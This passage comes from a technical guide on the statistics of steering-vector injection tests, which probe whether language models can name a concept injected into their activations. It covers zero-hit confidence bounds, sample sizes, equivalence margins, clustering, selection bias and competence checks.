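A model that can sometimes name the concept may still score zero by chance, so the tester needs a confidence interval. This is a range calculated by a method that should include the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. The share the method actually achieves is its coverage. The interval accounts only for chance, so errors by the judge and missing answers need the separate treatment described earlier.

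### Why the textbook interval fails

Suppose $k$ of $n$ trials are hits (correct answers), so the observed rate is $\hat{p} = k/n$. The usual 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

With no hits, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even after a single trial. The formula estimates uncertainty from the spread of the observed results, and identical results have no spread. The bootstrap fails for the same reason. It redraws the observed trials many times and recalculates the rate each time, but when every trial is a miss, every recalculated rate is 0%.

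The textbook interval remains unreliable when there are a few hits. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates its coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage is 94.5% at 591 trials but 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one hit, which occur about 15% of the time. At 591 trials, the interval from a one-hit sample has an upper limit of 0.5006%, just above the true rate. At 592 trials, the limit is 0.4997%, so the interval misses the true rate. Running more trials doesn't reliably prevent this, because similar drops occur at 954, 1,279 and 1,583 trials.

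Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small language-model evaluations with true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over all rates, but Brown and colleagues show that for any fixed number of trials, coverage falls to zero as the true rate approaches zero.

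### Three bounds that work at zero

The Clopper–Pearson interval asks which true rates could plausibly have produced the result. Its upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer hits would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more would:

$$P(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025 \qquad P(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025$$

With no hits, the lower limit is 0 and the first equation becomes $(1-p_U)^n = 0.025$, so

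$$p_U = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the spread from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. With $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm \dfrac{z}{2n}\sqrt{4n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

At zero hits, they are 0 and $z^2/(n+z^2)$.

The next table gives all three intervals for published false-alarm counts. Lederman and Mahowald ran the first two controls, Lindsey ran the third, and *Did I See It or Think It?* reports the fourth.

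| Model | False alarms | Textbook | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0 of 30 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.6% | 0% to 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Anthropic's production models | 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 of 972 | −0.04% to 0.66% | 0.06% to 0.90% | 0.11% to 0.90% |

In the first row, Qwen's best detection rate, 53.9%, is far above any false-alarm rate consistent with no false alarms in 30 control trials. But at Qwen's worst layer, Lederman and Mahowald measured a detection rate of only 3.6%. If the false-alarm rate were also 3.6%, 30 control trials would produce no false alarms about a third of the time, so this control can't show that detection at that layer was real.

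An interval also covers only the conditions the tester sampled. Gemma's three false alarms in 972 trials suggest a rate below 1%, but *Did I See It or Think It?* also tried a paraphrase of the prompt, and with it Gemma reported an injected thought on 93% of object pictures when nothing had been injected.

#### The rule of three

When a tester only needs to know how high the rate could be, a one-sided bound is enough. With no hits, the one-sided 95% limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this is close to

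$$p_U \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this rule of three in a 1983 paper for doctors, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for more than 30 cases. For 0 events in 50 trials, the rule gives an upper limit of 6%, and the exact one-sided limit is 5.8%.

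The two-sided limit for the same count is 7.1%. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end, but with no hits the lower limit is zero, which can't be above the true rate. The upper limit is therefore a 97.5% bound rather than a 95% one. Either convention is fine if the tester states which one they used.

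The rule of three applies only to zero hits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose a model scores 0 of 30 on each of ten concepts. Averaging the ten one-sided limits gives 9.5%, while pooling the 300 trials bounds the average rate over the ten concepts at 1.0%.

#### Which one to use

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or the similar Jeffreys interval, for up to 40 trials. Above 40, they prefer the simpler Agresti–Coull interval, which at the 95% level means adding two hits and two misses before applying the textbook formula. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Both groups reject Clopper–Pearson as a general-purpose method because it is usually wider than necessary.

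Clopper–Pearson is still the safer choice for claiming that a rate is close to zero. Its coverage never falls below the stated level, whereas Brown and colleagues note that the coverage of Wilson and Jeffreys intervals drops sharply very close to 0% and 100%. For 0 of 300, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is 0.89%. A model with a true rate of 0.9% would produce that result 6.6% of the time, so the limit would wrongly exclude the true rate more often than the stated 5%. This small error favours the claim that the model can't name the concept.

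A Bayesian interval combines the data with a prior, a distribution describing which rates were plausible beforehand. With a uniform prior, the result is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$. The choice of prior matters most when there are no hits. For 0 of 30, the one-sided 95% limit is 9.2% with a uniform prior and about 6.2% with the Jeffreys prior, although both are meant to be uninformative. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues from such conflicts that analysts should build real knowledge into the prior. That is sound advice for private decisions, but a sceptical reader is unlikely to accept a prior that favours low rates as evidence of a low rate.

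According to the same paper, upper limits can backfire when analysts use them as cautious estimates in later calculations. To be careful, a tester running an injection test might subtract the upper limit of the floor from the injected score. With a floor of 0 of 30 and a score of 10%, the result is 10% − 11.6% = −1.6%, so the model appears to identify nothing. Overstating the floor is cautious when testing a claim that a model can introspect, but it makes a claim that the concept is covert easier to support.

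### How many trials a bound needs

To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1%, a tester who sees no hits needs enough trials that a model with a 1% rate would produce none at most 5% of the time:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

The answer is 299 trials. Each hit that the tester is willing to allow raises the number.

| Hits allowed | To show a rate below 5% | Below 2% | Below 1% |
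|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 trials | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 386 | 773 |

The smallest design that can show a rate below 1%, 299 trials with no hits allowed, is rarely the best one. If the model's true rate is 0.2%, perhaps because of lucky guesses, the chance of no hits in 299 trials is only 55%, so the test would fail almost half the time. With 773 trials and up to three hits allowed, the test would show that the rate is below 1% about 93% of the time.

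The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans 299 trials, sees one hit and then continues to 473 gives the model two chances to pass. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass this combined procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### "Not significantly above the floor" does not mean "at the floor"

A small test is likely to find no significant difference between a model's score and the floor, whether or not the model can name the concept. Yet a common argument that a model can't name a concept relies on this result.

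Suppose the floor is 2% and the tester runs 50 injected trials. A model at the floor gets three or more hits 7.8% of the time and four or more 1.8% of the time, so the tester needs four hits for significance at the 5% level. A model that names the concept on 6% of trials, three times the floor, gets fewer than four hits 65% of the time, so most tests of such a model would find no significant identification.

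Research on unconscious learning has the same problem. In a contextual cuing experiment, people search for a target among distractors and get faster on displays that repeat. Researchers then test whether people recognise the repeated displays, and if recognition isn't significantly better than chance, they often conclude that the learning was unconscious. *Underpowered Samples, False Negatives, and Unconscious Learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2016) reviewed 181 of these awareness tests from 73 studies. When the tests that reported enough detail were pooled, recognition was above chance by 0.31 standard deviations.

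A study with 16 participants would find an effect of that size significant only about a fifth of the time, and raising this to 80% would take about 84 participants. A literature of small studies can therefore contain mostly "unaware" results even if participants are, on average, slightly aware. This makes many non-significant awareness tests poor evidence of unconscious learning, although the pooled result doesn't show that recognition caused the faster searches. In an injection test, the concept's effect on behaviour corresponds to the faster searches, and the naming question corresponds to the recognition test.

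### Testing against a margin

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester starts from the assumption that the model identifies the concept at a rate above the floor by at least the margin, written $\delta$, and has to find evidence against it:

$$H_0:\; p_{\text{injected}} - p_{\text{floor}} \ge \delta$$

The tester rejects $H_0$ if the one-sided 95% upper limit for the difference is below $\delta$. A small test now makes the claim harder to support, because its upper limit will be high.

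The next table shows how the two kinds of test can disagree. It assumes a known floor of 0.5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, so the upper limit for the score has to be below 2.5%.

| Hits | Score | One-sided 95% upper limit | Significantly above the floor? | Within the margin? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 5.8% | No | Not shown | Too few trials |
| 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 1.3% | No | Yes | Negligible identification |
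| 10 of 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.7% | Yes | Yes | Real but negligible identification |
| 8 of 100 | 8.0% | 14.0% | Yes | No | The model identifies some concepts |

The first row has the lowest score but doesn't support a claim of negligible identification. The third row is consistent because a large test can detect an effect too small to matter for the claim.

This is half of an equivalence test. The full test also checks that the score isn't below the floor by more than the margin. Only the upper check is essential for a covert concept, but a score well below the floor would mean that the injection makes the right answer less likely, as happened with "death" in the nine-concept list.

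The tester has to base the margin on an argument about what would count as identification, and fix it before seeing the scores, because a tester who chooses it afterwards can make any upper limit pass. One reasonable choice is a tenth of the score that a capable model reaches on the same test. Gemma-3-27B's score of 31.3% would give a margin of about 3 percentage points.

The number of trials needed depends on the floor. With a 3-point margin and a floor of practically zero, 99 open-ended trials without a hit are enough. On a balanced list of nine, the floor is 11.1% and the upper limit must be below 14.1%. A model that only guesses would need roughly 780 trials to have an 80% chance of passing, because hit rates vary much more around 11% than around zero. Closed lists are good at revealing partial knowledge, but they need many more trials than open-ended questions to show that a model has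 none.

### Comparing the injected arm with the null arm

The calculations above treat the floor as known. When it comes from a separate null arm, it has its own sampling error, so the tester needs an interval for the difference between the two rates.

#### Separate trials in each arm

The textbook interval for a difference has the same fault as before. With no hits in either arm, it has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues mention a better method that Newcombe published in 1998, which builds the interval from the two Wilson intervals. If $l_1, u_1$ are the Wilson limits for the injected arm, $l_2, u_2$ are those for the null arm, and $d = \hat{p}_1 - \hat{p}_2$, the limits are

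$$d - \sqrt{(\hat{p}_1 - l_1)^2 + (u_2 - \hat{p}_2)^2} \quad\text{and}\quad d + \sqrt{(u_1 - \hat{p}_1)^2 + (\hat{p}_2 - l_2)^2}$$

For 0 of 50 in both arms, the difference is 0, with a 95% interval from −7.1 to +7.1 points. For 4 of 300 injected trials and 2 of 300 null trials, the difference is 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +2.8. The one-sided 95% upper limit, using $z = 1.645$, is 2.3 points, so this result passes with a margin of 3 points but fails with a margin of 2.

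Bowyer and colleagues say that Newcombe's method isn't in standard software libraries, and suggest a Bayesian calculation that takes a few lines of code. The tester draws a few thousand values from each arm's Beta distribution, subtracts them in pairs and uses percentiles of the differences as the ends of the interval. In their simulations, these intervals had close to the intended coverage even with very few trials.

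#### The same concepts in both arms

If each concept appears once in each arm, the trials form pairs. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the injected trial is a hit, and $c$ the number in which only the null trial is. Pairs with two hits or two misses cancel, so the difference and its approximate standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

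Pairing helps most when default answers are common. Suppose the model names ten of 200 paired concepts in both arms, because they match its default answers or because the judge is lenient. It names another three only with the injection and one only without it, so the scores are 6.5% with the injection and 5.5% without. The standard error of the difference is 2.4 points if the arms are treated as unrelated, but 1.0 with the paired formula. When almost every answer in both arms is wrong, pairing gains little because there are few shared hits to cancel.

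The paired formula is also unreliable when there are few mismatched pairs, and it gives an interval of zero width when there are none. Bowyer and colleagues found that all the non-Bayesian methods they tried performed badly on small paired samples, and they recommend a paired Bayesian model. A simpler, conservative upper bound comes from the rate of pairs in which only the injected trial is a hit. The true difference can't exceed that rate, so a Clopper–Pearson upper limit for the rate also bounds the difference. In this example, 3 such pairs out of 200 give a one-sided 95% upper limit of 3.8 percentage points.

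A shuffled-label floor reuses the answers from the injected trials, so it is not independent of the score and needs different treatment. If the data contain enough hits for resampling to work, the tester can resample whole concepts and recalculate both the score and the floor each time.

### Repeated trials on the same concepts

Every interval so far assumes that the trials are independent. Twenty trials with the same bread vector are not independent, because a model that can name bread will tend to succeed on many of them and a model that can't will fail on nearly all.

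The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between concepts. At 0, repeated trials on bread are as informative as trials on new concepts. At 1, the model always gets a given concept right or always gets it wrong, so repeats add nothing. With $m$ trials per concept, the variance of the overall score increases by the design effect:

$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

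Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

*Did I See It or Think It?* gives enough detail to estimate $\rho$ for naming. The researchers sampled five answers from Gemma-3-27B for each of 150 concepts, 750 in all. Gemma named the concept in 32.1% of them, with a published 95% interval from 26.0% to 39.2%. That interval is about twice as wide as it would be if the answers were independent, so the variance is about 3.9 times as large. This implies a $\rho$ of about 0.73 and an effective sample of about 190. The correct answers also cluster by concept. Gemma named 70 of the 150 concepts at least once, but it would have named about 128 if every concept had the same 32.1% chance each time.

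*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the design effect on maths and programming evaluations. In one benchmark, which contains many variants of each question template, $\rho$ was 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 points. With 100 problems from ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score only 51% of the time.

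The next table uses $\rho = 0.73$ to show what we could conclude about concepts in general from a test with no hits, if the tester had chosen the concepts at random.

| Concepts × trials each | Total trials | Effective sample | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 200 × 5 | 1,000 | 255 | 1.2% |
| 50 × 20 | 1,000 | 67 | 4.4% |
| 10 × 100 | 1,000 | 14 | 20% |
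| 3 × 4,680 | 14,040 | 4 | 52% |

The last row has the same size as the Qwen3-32B test described earlier, which produced one correct name in 14,040 trials on three concepts. For those three concepts, the two-sided 95% upper limit on the rate of correct naming, averaged over the layers and strengths in the test, is about 0.04%. The test gives little information about other concepts. Even if the tester had drawn the three at random and the model could never name any of them, the model might still be able to name up to 63% of all concepts ($1 - 0.05^{1/3}$). The tester actually chose them because they had behaved differently from one another in earlier work on another model, so no formula can extend the result to concepts in general.

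$\rho$ is itself uncertain when the naming rate is near zero. If a model always names one concept in 100 and never names the others, its average rate is 1% and its $\rho$ is 1, but a tester can't detect this from data without hits. The safest approach is to count concepts instead of trials. The earlier sample-size table then applies. To show that the model can name fewer than 5% of concepts, a tester needs to test 59 randomly chosen concepts and find that the model names none of them. Lederman and Mahowald's design uses trials efficiently because each cell has one trial on each of 821 concepts. Pooling their 75 cells for Qwen gives 61,575 trials, but still only 821 concepts.

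#### Resampling by concept

When a test has some hits, the tester can avoid estimating $\rho$ by resampling concepts. With 150 concepts, the tester draws 150 at random with replacement, keeps all the trials for each concept drawn, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the 95% interval.

If the test also repeats prompts or sentences, those need resampling too. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models can change their own activations on request, resampled both sentences and concepts 2,000 times. Some of its averages cover 50 sentences but only ten concepts, and ten is few for this method. Qiu found that 95% intervals from resampling templates had 97% coverage with 50 templates and 85% with ten. On the programming benchmark, intervals from resampling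 code repositories had 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

Qiu's remedy is to estimate $\rho$ from earlier results and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For ten templates, this raised coverage to 93%. An injection tester could estimate $\rho$ from a cell where the model names some concepts. Qiu cautions that $\rho$ depends on both the model and the test, so trying a range of values is better than borrowing one from another model. With no hits, the textbook interval has zero width, so multiplying it has no effect. In that case, the tester should put the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, as in the table above.

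### Choosing a cell after seeing the results

A tester looking for a covert concept will usually try many layers and strengths and then pick the combination with the lowest identification rate. The measured rate for that combination will tend to be lower than its true rate.

Suppose a tester tries 40 cells with 30 trials each, and the model's true identification rate is 10% in every one. The chance of no hits in a given cell is $0.9^{30}$, or 4.2%, and the chance that at least one of the 40 cells has no hits is 82%. If one does, the tester picks it and reports a one-sided 95% upper limit of 9.5%, which excludes the true rate. The formula for this limit is correct for a cell chosen in advance, but the tester chose this one because it had no hits.

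Fresh trials remove the bias that comes from choosing a cell by its results. If the tester runs the chosen cell again, the model will name the concept about three times in 30, and the interval from the new trials alone will have its stated coverage. The tester can also correct for the search by dividing the 5% error rate by the number of cells. With 40 cells, this raises the upper limit for 0 of 30 from 9.5% to 20%. To get the corrected limit below 1%, the tester would need 666 trials without a hit in the chosen cell, and would have to run 666 in every cell because the choice is made after the trials. A search with 30 trials per cell, followed by 299 fresh trials in the chosen cell, can reach the same bound with far fewer trials.

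Picking the highest-scoring cell has the opposite bias and tends to overstate the rate. Gemma scored five points lower on the concepts that were not used to choose its layer and strength. This bias would produce such a drop, but with so few concepts it could also be due to chance.

Selecting concepts causes the same problem as selecting cells. In the test with five answers per concept, Gemma never named 80 of the 150 concepts. It may still be able to name some of them, because a concept that it names 20% of the time would score 0 of 5 about a third of the time. For a concept that scores 0 of 5, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the naming rate is 45%.

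Shanks described this mistake in psychology in *Regressive Research* (2017). When a group as a whole shows some awareness, researchers sometimes pick out the participants who scored at or below chance on the awareness test and look for unconscious effects in them. But each score is partly luck. If everyone has a true accuracy of 60% on 20 two-choice questions, about a quarter will get ten or fewer right and look unaware. On a second test, their average would return to 60%, which is called regression to the mean.

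The fresh trials should match the claim. To test a claim about one concept in one cell, the tester can keep the concept and vary the sampling seed and prompt wording, but a claim about concepts in general also needs new concepts. In both cases, the tester has to fix the layer, strength, scoring rule, margin and number of trials before running the fresh trials, and exclude the search trials from the final count.

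## Checking that the concept acts and that the model still works

A tight upper limit on the naming rate shows only that correct answers are rare, which would also be true if the injection had no effect or the model were broken. Before calling a concept covert, the tester therefore has to show that the injection measurably shifts the model's behaviour towards the concept, and that the model still answers questions it can answer without the injection. Both checks have to be made in the condition where the naming rate is low.

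Both checks need to use the same concept, layer, strength and timing as the naming test. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked their vectors by injecting them while the model was writing, and the cat vector made it talk about cats unprompted. In the identification test, however, they removed the vector before asking the question, so the model may have failed to pick "cats" because the injection no longer had any effect.

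### Measuring the effect on behaviour

The simplest measure is the number of outputs that mention the concept. Suppose a tester generates 40 short stories with the bread vector and 40 without, and bread appears in 18 of the first set and 2 of the second. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 22 to 56 by Newcombe's method. Forty stories per set are enough here because the tester only has to show an effect clearly above zero, whereas showing that the identification rate is close to zero takes hundreds of trials.

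Any strong injection might push the model towards homely scenes with food in them, so the comparison with ordinary stories doesn't show that the effect is specific to bread. Wu and colleagues address this in their Qwen3 experiments by testing concepts in matched pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo or Einstein and Shakespeare. Each concept has its own list of target and control words, and five random directions provide a further baseline. If a Paris vector raises words about Tokyo as much as words about Paris, it has an effect, but a tester shouldn't expect the model to report it as "Paris".

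A judge model can catch influences that a word count misses, such as a story about kneading dough that never mentions bread. But depending on its instructions, the judge can also rate a broken model as strongly influenced. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the judge accepts any word linked to the concept, even if the text makes no sense. That rule suits a study of whether the concept appears at all, but it counts "bread bread bread" as a full success.

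One solution is to score the quality of the reply along with the presence of the concept. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, uses a judge to score each reply 0, 1 or 2 on the presence of the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency. It combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 0 therefore gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. The combined score is useful for ranking methods. For a claim about a covert concept, the tester should also publish the three scores separately, because a combined score of zero could mean an inert injection or a broken model.

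### A grid search with competence gates

A prototype tool published on the forum LessWrong in 2026 makes both checks in every cell. It searches across layers and strengths for cells where the injection changes the model's writing but the model rarely names the concept. The earlier result of one correct name in 14,040 trials on Qwen3-32B came from this tool.

| What it measures | Prompts | Scoring | Required to keep the cell |
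|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Four open-ended prompts, such as "Tell me a short story." | A judge compares the reply with one written without injection, from 0 to 10 | None |
| Coherence | The same four prompts | A judge that isn't told the concept scores the reply from 0 to 10 | Above 7 |
| Factual knowledge | Four questions, such as why the Moon has phases | Keywords | At least 75% |
| Short answers | 17 × 23, and the capital of Australia | Correct or not | At least 75% |
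| Identification | The prefilled naming question, 30 times with different trial numbers | A judge applies a strict match | None |

The effect judge needs the uninjected reply because a model's ordinary writing varies. Without any injection, Gemma-3-27B sometimes writes about a lighthouse keeper and sometimes about a bookshop, so a change of story isn't an effect. The judge scores only how much more of the concept the injected reply contains than the uninjected one. A score of 4 to 6 means the concept is a visible theme, and 10 means it has taken over the reply. The tool reports the average score as a percentage.

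Hiding the concept from the coherence judge is also a good choice. A judge that is told the concept is silk might excuse an odd passage about silk, or mark down a readable one for being about silk.

One of the open-ended prompts asks the model to describe what it notices about its own thinking. If the model replies that it keeps thinking about silk, the tool counts this as an effect on behaviour, although the reply comes close to correctly identifying the injected concept. A tester should score this prompt separately and measure the effect on tasks that don't involve introspection.

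The gates also have too few questions to be reliable. If the tester asks each question once, a cell passes when the model correctly answers at least three of the four factual questions and both short ones. Assuming independent errors, a model that the injection has reduced to 70% accuracy would still pass both sets about 32% of the time, while a model with 95% accuracy would fail about 11% of the time. In a sweep over hundreds of cells, many damaged ones could pass. The questions are also easy, so an injection could impair the model on harder tasks while it still correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia.

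#### Silk and garlic

The tester ran the tool with only three concepts, "garlic", "silk" and "wrists", on two models. In Gemma-3-27B, the best silk cell was at layer 29, at 85% of the highest strength that the model tolerated there, and had an effect of 48.2% and an identification rate of 0%. The model passed the gates and still completed its tasks when the tester tried further prompts by hand. For garlic, by contrast, almost every cell with an effect above 30% had an identification rate above 90%. The tester didn't consider the wrists results reliable, because they came from too few trials.

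The garlic result shows that the same question can detect identification in the same model when the injection has a similar-sized effect on writing, so the zero for silk isn't simply due to a question that never works. But the two vectors may differ in how directly they promote their own concept's name. Without an injection, Gemma almost always says "apple" after this prefill, and the garlic vector may just be better at displacing that answer.

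Silk is therefore a good candidate for a covert concept, but the evidence isn't yet strong enough to call it one. Even if Gemma never named silk in the tool's standard 30 prompts, the true naming rate could be as high as 9.5%, and the tester picked this cell from a large search because of its low score. The cell needs fresh naming trials. The tool's competence questions also don't show that Gemma could complete a prefilled sentence with a word other than "apple" while the silk vector was active.

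#### What the Qwen3-32B result can support

On Qwen3-32B, the largest effect in any cell was 5.6%, or about half a point on the ten-point scale. A faint trace of the concept in one reply out of four would be enough to produce it. It is also the highest of many noisy scores, so some of it may be luck. The vectors hardly influenced the model, so we can learn little about introspection from the single correct name in 14,040 trials.

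The tester suggests that the injections were too weak or that Qwen models are less willing to report them. The second explanation is less convincing here, because the prefill already commits the model to reporting an injection, and unwillingness to report would not explain why silk hardly appeared in the stories. Weak injections would explain both results. The tool searched for the highest strength the model could tolerate at each layer, starting from a ceiling based on other papers. If Qwen3-32B still worked normally at that ceiling, the tool would not have tried anything stronger.

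The vectors may also have been poor. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts that seemed impossible to steer with worked after small changes to the tokens and layers used to compute their vectors. The tester has since changed how the tool computes vectors because of problems during the Qwen runs. The result supports only the conclusion that these three vectors were close to inert in Qwen3-32B at the strengths tried. A test of covert concepts in this model would need better vectors or higher strengths.

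### Whether the vector carries the concept on its label

A vector can change the model's behaviour without representing the concept it is labelled with. The test can then mark an accurate answer wrong, as with the earlier answer "kitchen" for a poor bread vector.

This happened in one of the tool's own examples. At too high a strength, the silk vector changed the name of a story's hero from Tiber to Silas. The tester attributes this to the vector promoting "Sil", the first token of "Silk", which the model then completed as a name. The vector changed the story through the spelling of the word rather than anything about fabric.

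*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, ICML 2026) tested whether vectors represent the concepts they are labelled with. It used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, each of which can be labelled with a concept. If a vector for bread represents bread, the bread feature should be among the vector's main features. Shukla checked 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, using four ways of making vectors at five layers. For every method and layer, the matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly above chance.

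Vectors computed directly from activations overlapped with some features, mostly ones for formatting and syntax. Vectors that Shukla trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour, yet they were almost at right angles to the features for their concepts. A strong effect is therefore poor evidence that a vector matches the model's own representation of the concept, at least as this kind of feature describes it.

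That last condition matters because a missing feature could mean either that the vector lacks the concept or that the autoencoder has no good feature for it. Wu, Arora and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting concepts in Gemma-2 models than a simple difference between average activations. Shukla's result is a reason to check the label, but it doesn't show that vectors with clear effects on writing are generally mislabelled.

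Reading the words a vector most promotes isn't a reliable check either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* describes vectors that make a model carry out a task with more than 90% accuracy but give an incoherent list when converted directly into words. It can also be wrong to assume that a vector represents a concept because it changes the model's behavior as expected. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes directions in three models that turned wrong judgments about arithmetic into right ones, so they looked like a representation of truth. However, a probe could read the model's own prediction from those directions perfectly, but the correct answer only at chance.

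The most relevant check for an injection test is whether a judge who doesn't know the label can recover it from the model's behaviour. The tester can collect 20 stories the model writes under injection for each of nine concepts, mix them up, and have the judge pick the concept behind each one from the same list the model gets. If the judge picks "bread" for 17 of the 20 bread stories, the vector carries something much closer to bread than to music or fear. Adding "kitchen" and "flour" to the judge's list would show how precise the label is. Deleting the word "bread" from the stories before judging would show whether the influence goes beyond that word.

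This check also measures behaviour and identification on the same scale. If the judge recovers the concept from 85% of the stories but the model picks it on 11% of trials, information about the concept is clearly present in the model's writing but not in its answers.

Building the vector from varied sentences also makes it less likely to depend on one spelling. Wu and colleagues computed each of their Qwen3 vectors from several Chinese and English sentences, some of which described the concept without naming it (for example, "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands").

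### How damage imitates ignorance

Garbled answers are an obvious sign of damage. Damage is harder to notice when the model still writes clearly but has become less certain about everything. In a closed-list test, such a model picks options more or less at random, so its answers look the same as those of a working model that can't identify the concept.

Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, found a pattern of this kind in yes-or-no questions. The study tested 50 concepts at seven layers and five strengths in 14 open models from five families. Like Hahami and colleagues, Sridharan subtracted the shift towards "YES" on factual questions from the shift on a detection question. The difference averaged only 0.01 across the models, but individual results ranged widely, including +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and −2.83 for one with 32 billion.

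The model's confidence before the injection explains much of this variation. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the 32-billion-parameter model initially scored "YES" 8.9 below "NO", and the injection narrowed the difference by 3.55. On the detection question, "YES" started 2.4 below "NO", and the injection narrowed the difference by 0.72. The factual shift was about five times as large, but in both cases the injection reduced the model's preference for "NO" by 30% to 40%.

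If injections simply favoured "YES", they should also strengthen a correct "YES". Sridharan therefore asked questions such as "Is the Earth round?" In several models, including Gemma-27B, injections pushed these answers towards "NO". In exceptions such as Mistral-123B, they moved further towards "YES". The pattern was clearer when Sridharan plotted individual questions instead of model averages. Strong preferences for either answer shrank towards zero.

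Sridharan also tested whether the shift depended on which concept was injected. Sridharan told the model, for example, that the researcher might have injected a thought about oceans, and asked whether it detected one. The injected vector was either the ocean vector or one for a very different concept, such as masquerades. Both vectors moved the answers towards "YES" by similar amounts, and the difference was not significant in any model.

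This is good evidence that a "yes" in these models often reflects a general disturbance, but weaker evidence that no information about the concept was available to them. The averages include every layer and strength in the sweep, so settings where the injection did nothing or broke the model could hide a difference in the settings where it worked. A yes-or-no answer is also a limited test of what a model can tell about a concept.

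In a reply to Sridharan's study, one of the researchers behind Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' paper pointed out that Sridharan left the injection on while the model answered. The researcher argued that an active vector adds a lot of noise and also makes the word for its concept more likely, and that stopping the injection before the question greatly reduces both problems. This is a fair defence of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results, which come from a different procedure. But a tester looking for a covert concept has good reason to keep the injection on, and Sridharan found the shrinkage under that condition.

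Sridharan didn't test multiple-choice questions, but the same shrinkage would have a large effect on them. Suppose the right option out of nine has a logit that is higher than each of the others by $g$. The model then picks it with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + 8}$$

The next table shows what happens if an injection shrinks every gap by the same proportion, for an easy question ($g = 6$) and for an injected concept about which the model has only weak information ($g = 1.5$).

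| Share of the gap that remains | Easy question | Injected concept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 36% |
| 50% | 72% | 21% |
| 25% | 36% | 15% |

At a quarter of the original gap, the model picks the injected concept on 15% of trials, not far above the 11.1% expected from guessing. A tester who runs only a few trials would probably miss the difference and conclude that the model had almost no information. But the right option is still the most probable in every row, so a tester who counts only the most probable option would see no damage. It is better to record the probabilities or sample the answers.

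### Known-answer questions in the same format

The table also suggests a way to detect this kind of damage. The tester keeps the injection on and asks questions that the model can answer, with the same list, shuffling, digits and any prefill as in the naming test. For a numbered list of nine concepts, the questions might be which one is a food, which one is an animal, and which one people can play on a piano. If the model gives the right digit for these questions but not for the question about the injection, the format and general damage are unlikely to explain its failure.

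Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show why the shared format matters. They asked a small Llama model whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. The model always answered "entailment", so it got every contradiction wrong. When they injected a steering vector only on the contradiction questions, accuracy on them rose to 100%, which seemed to show that the vector had repaired the model's reasoning.

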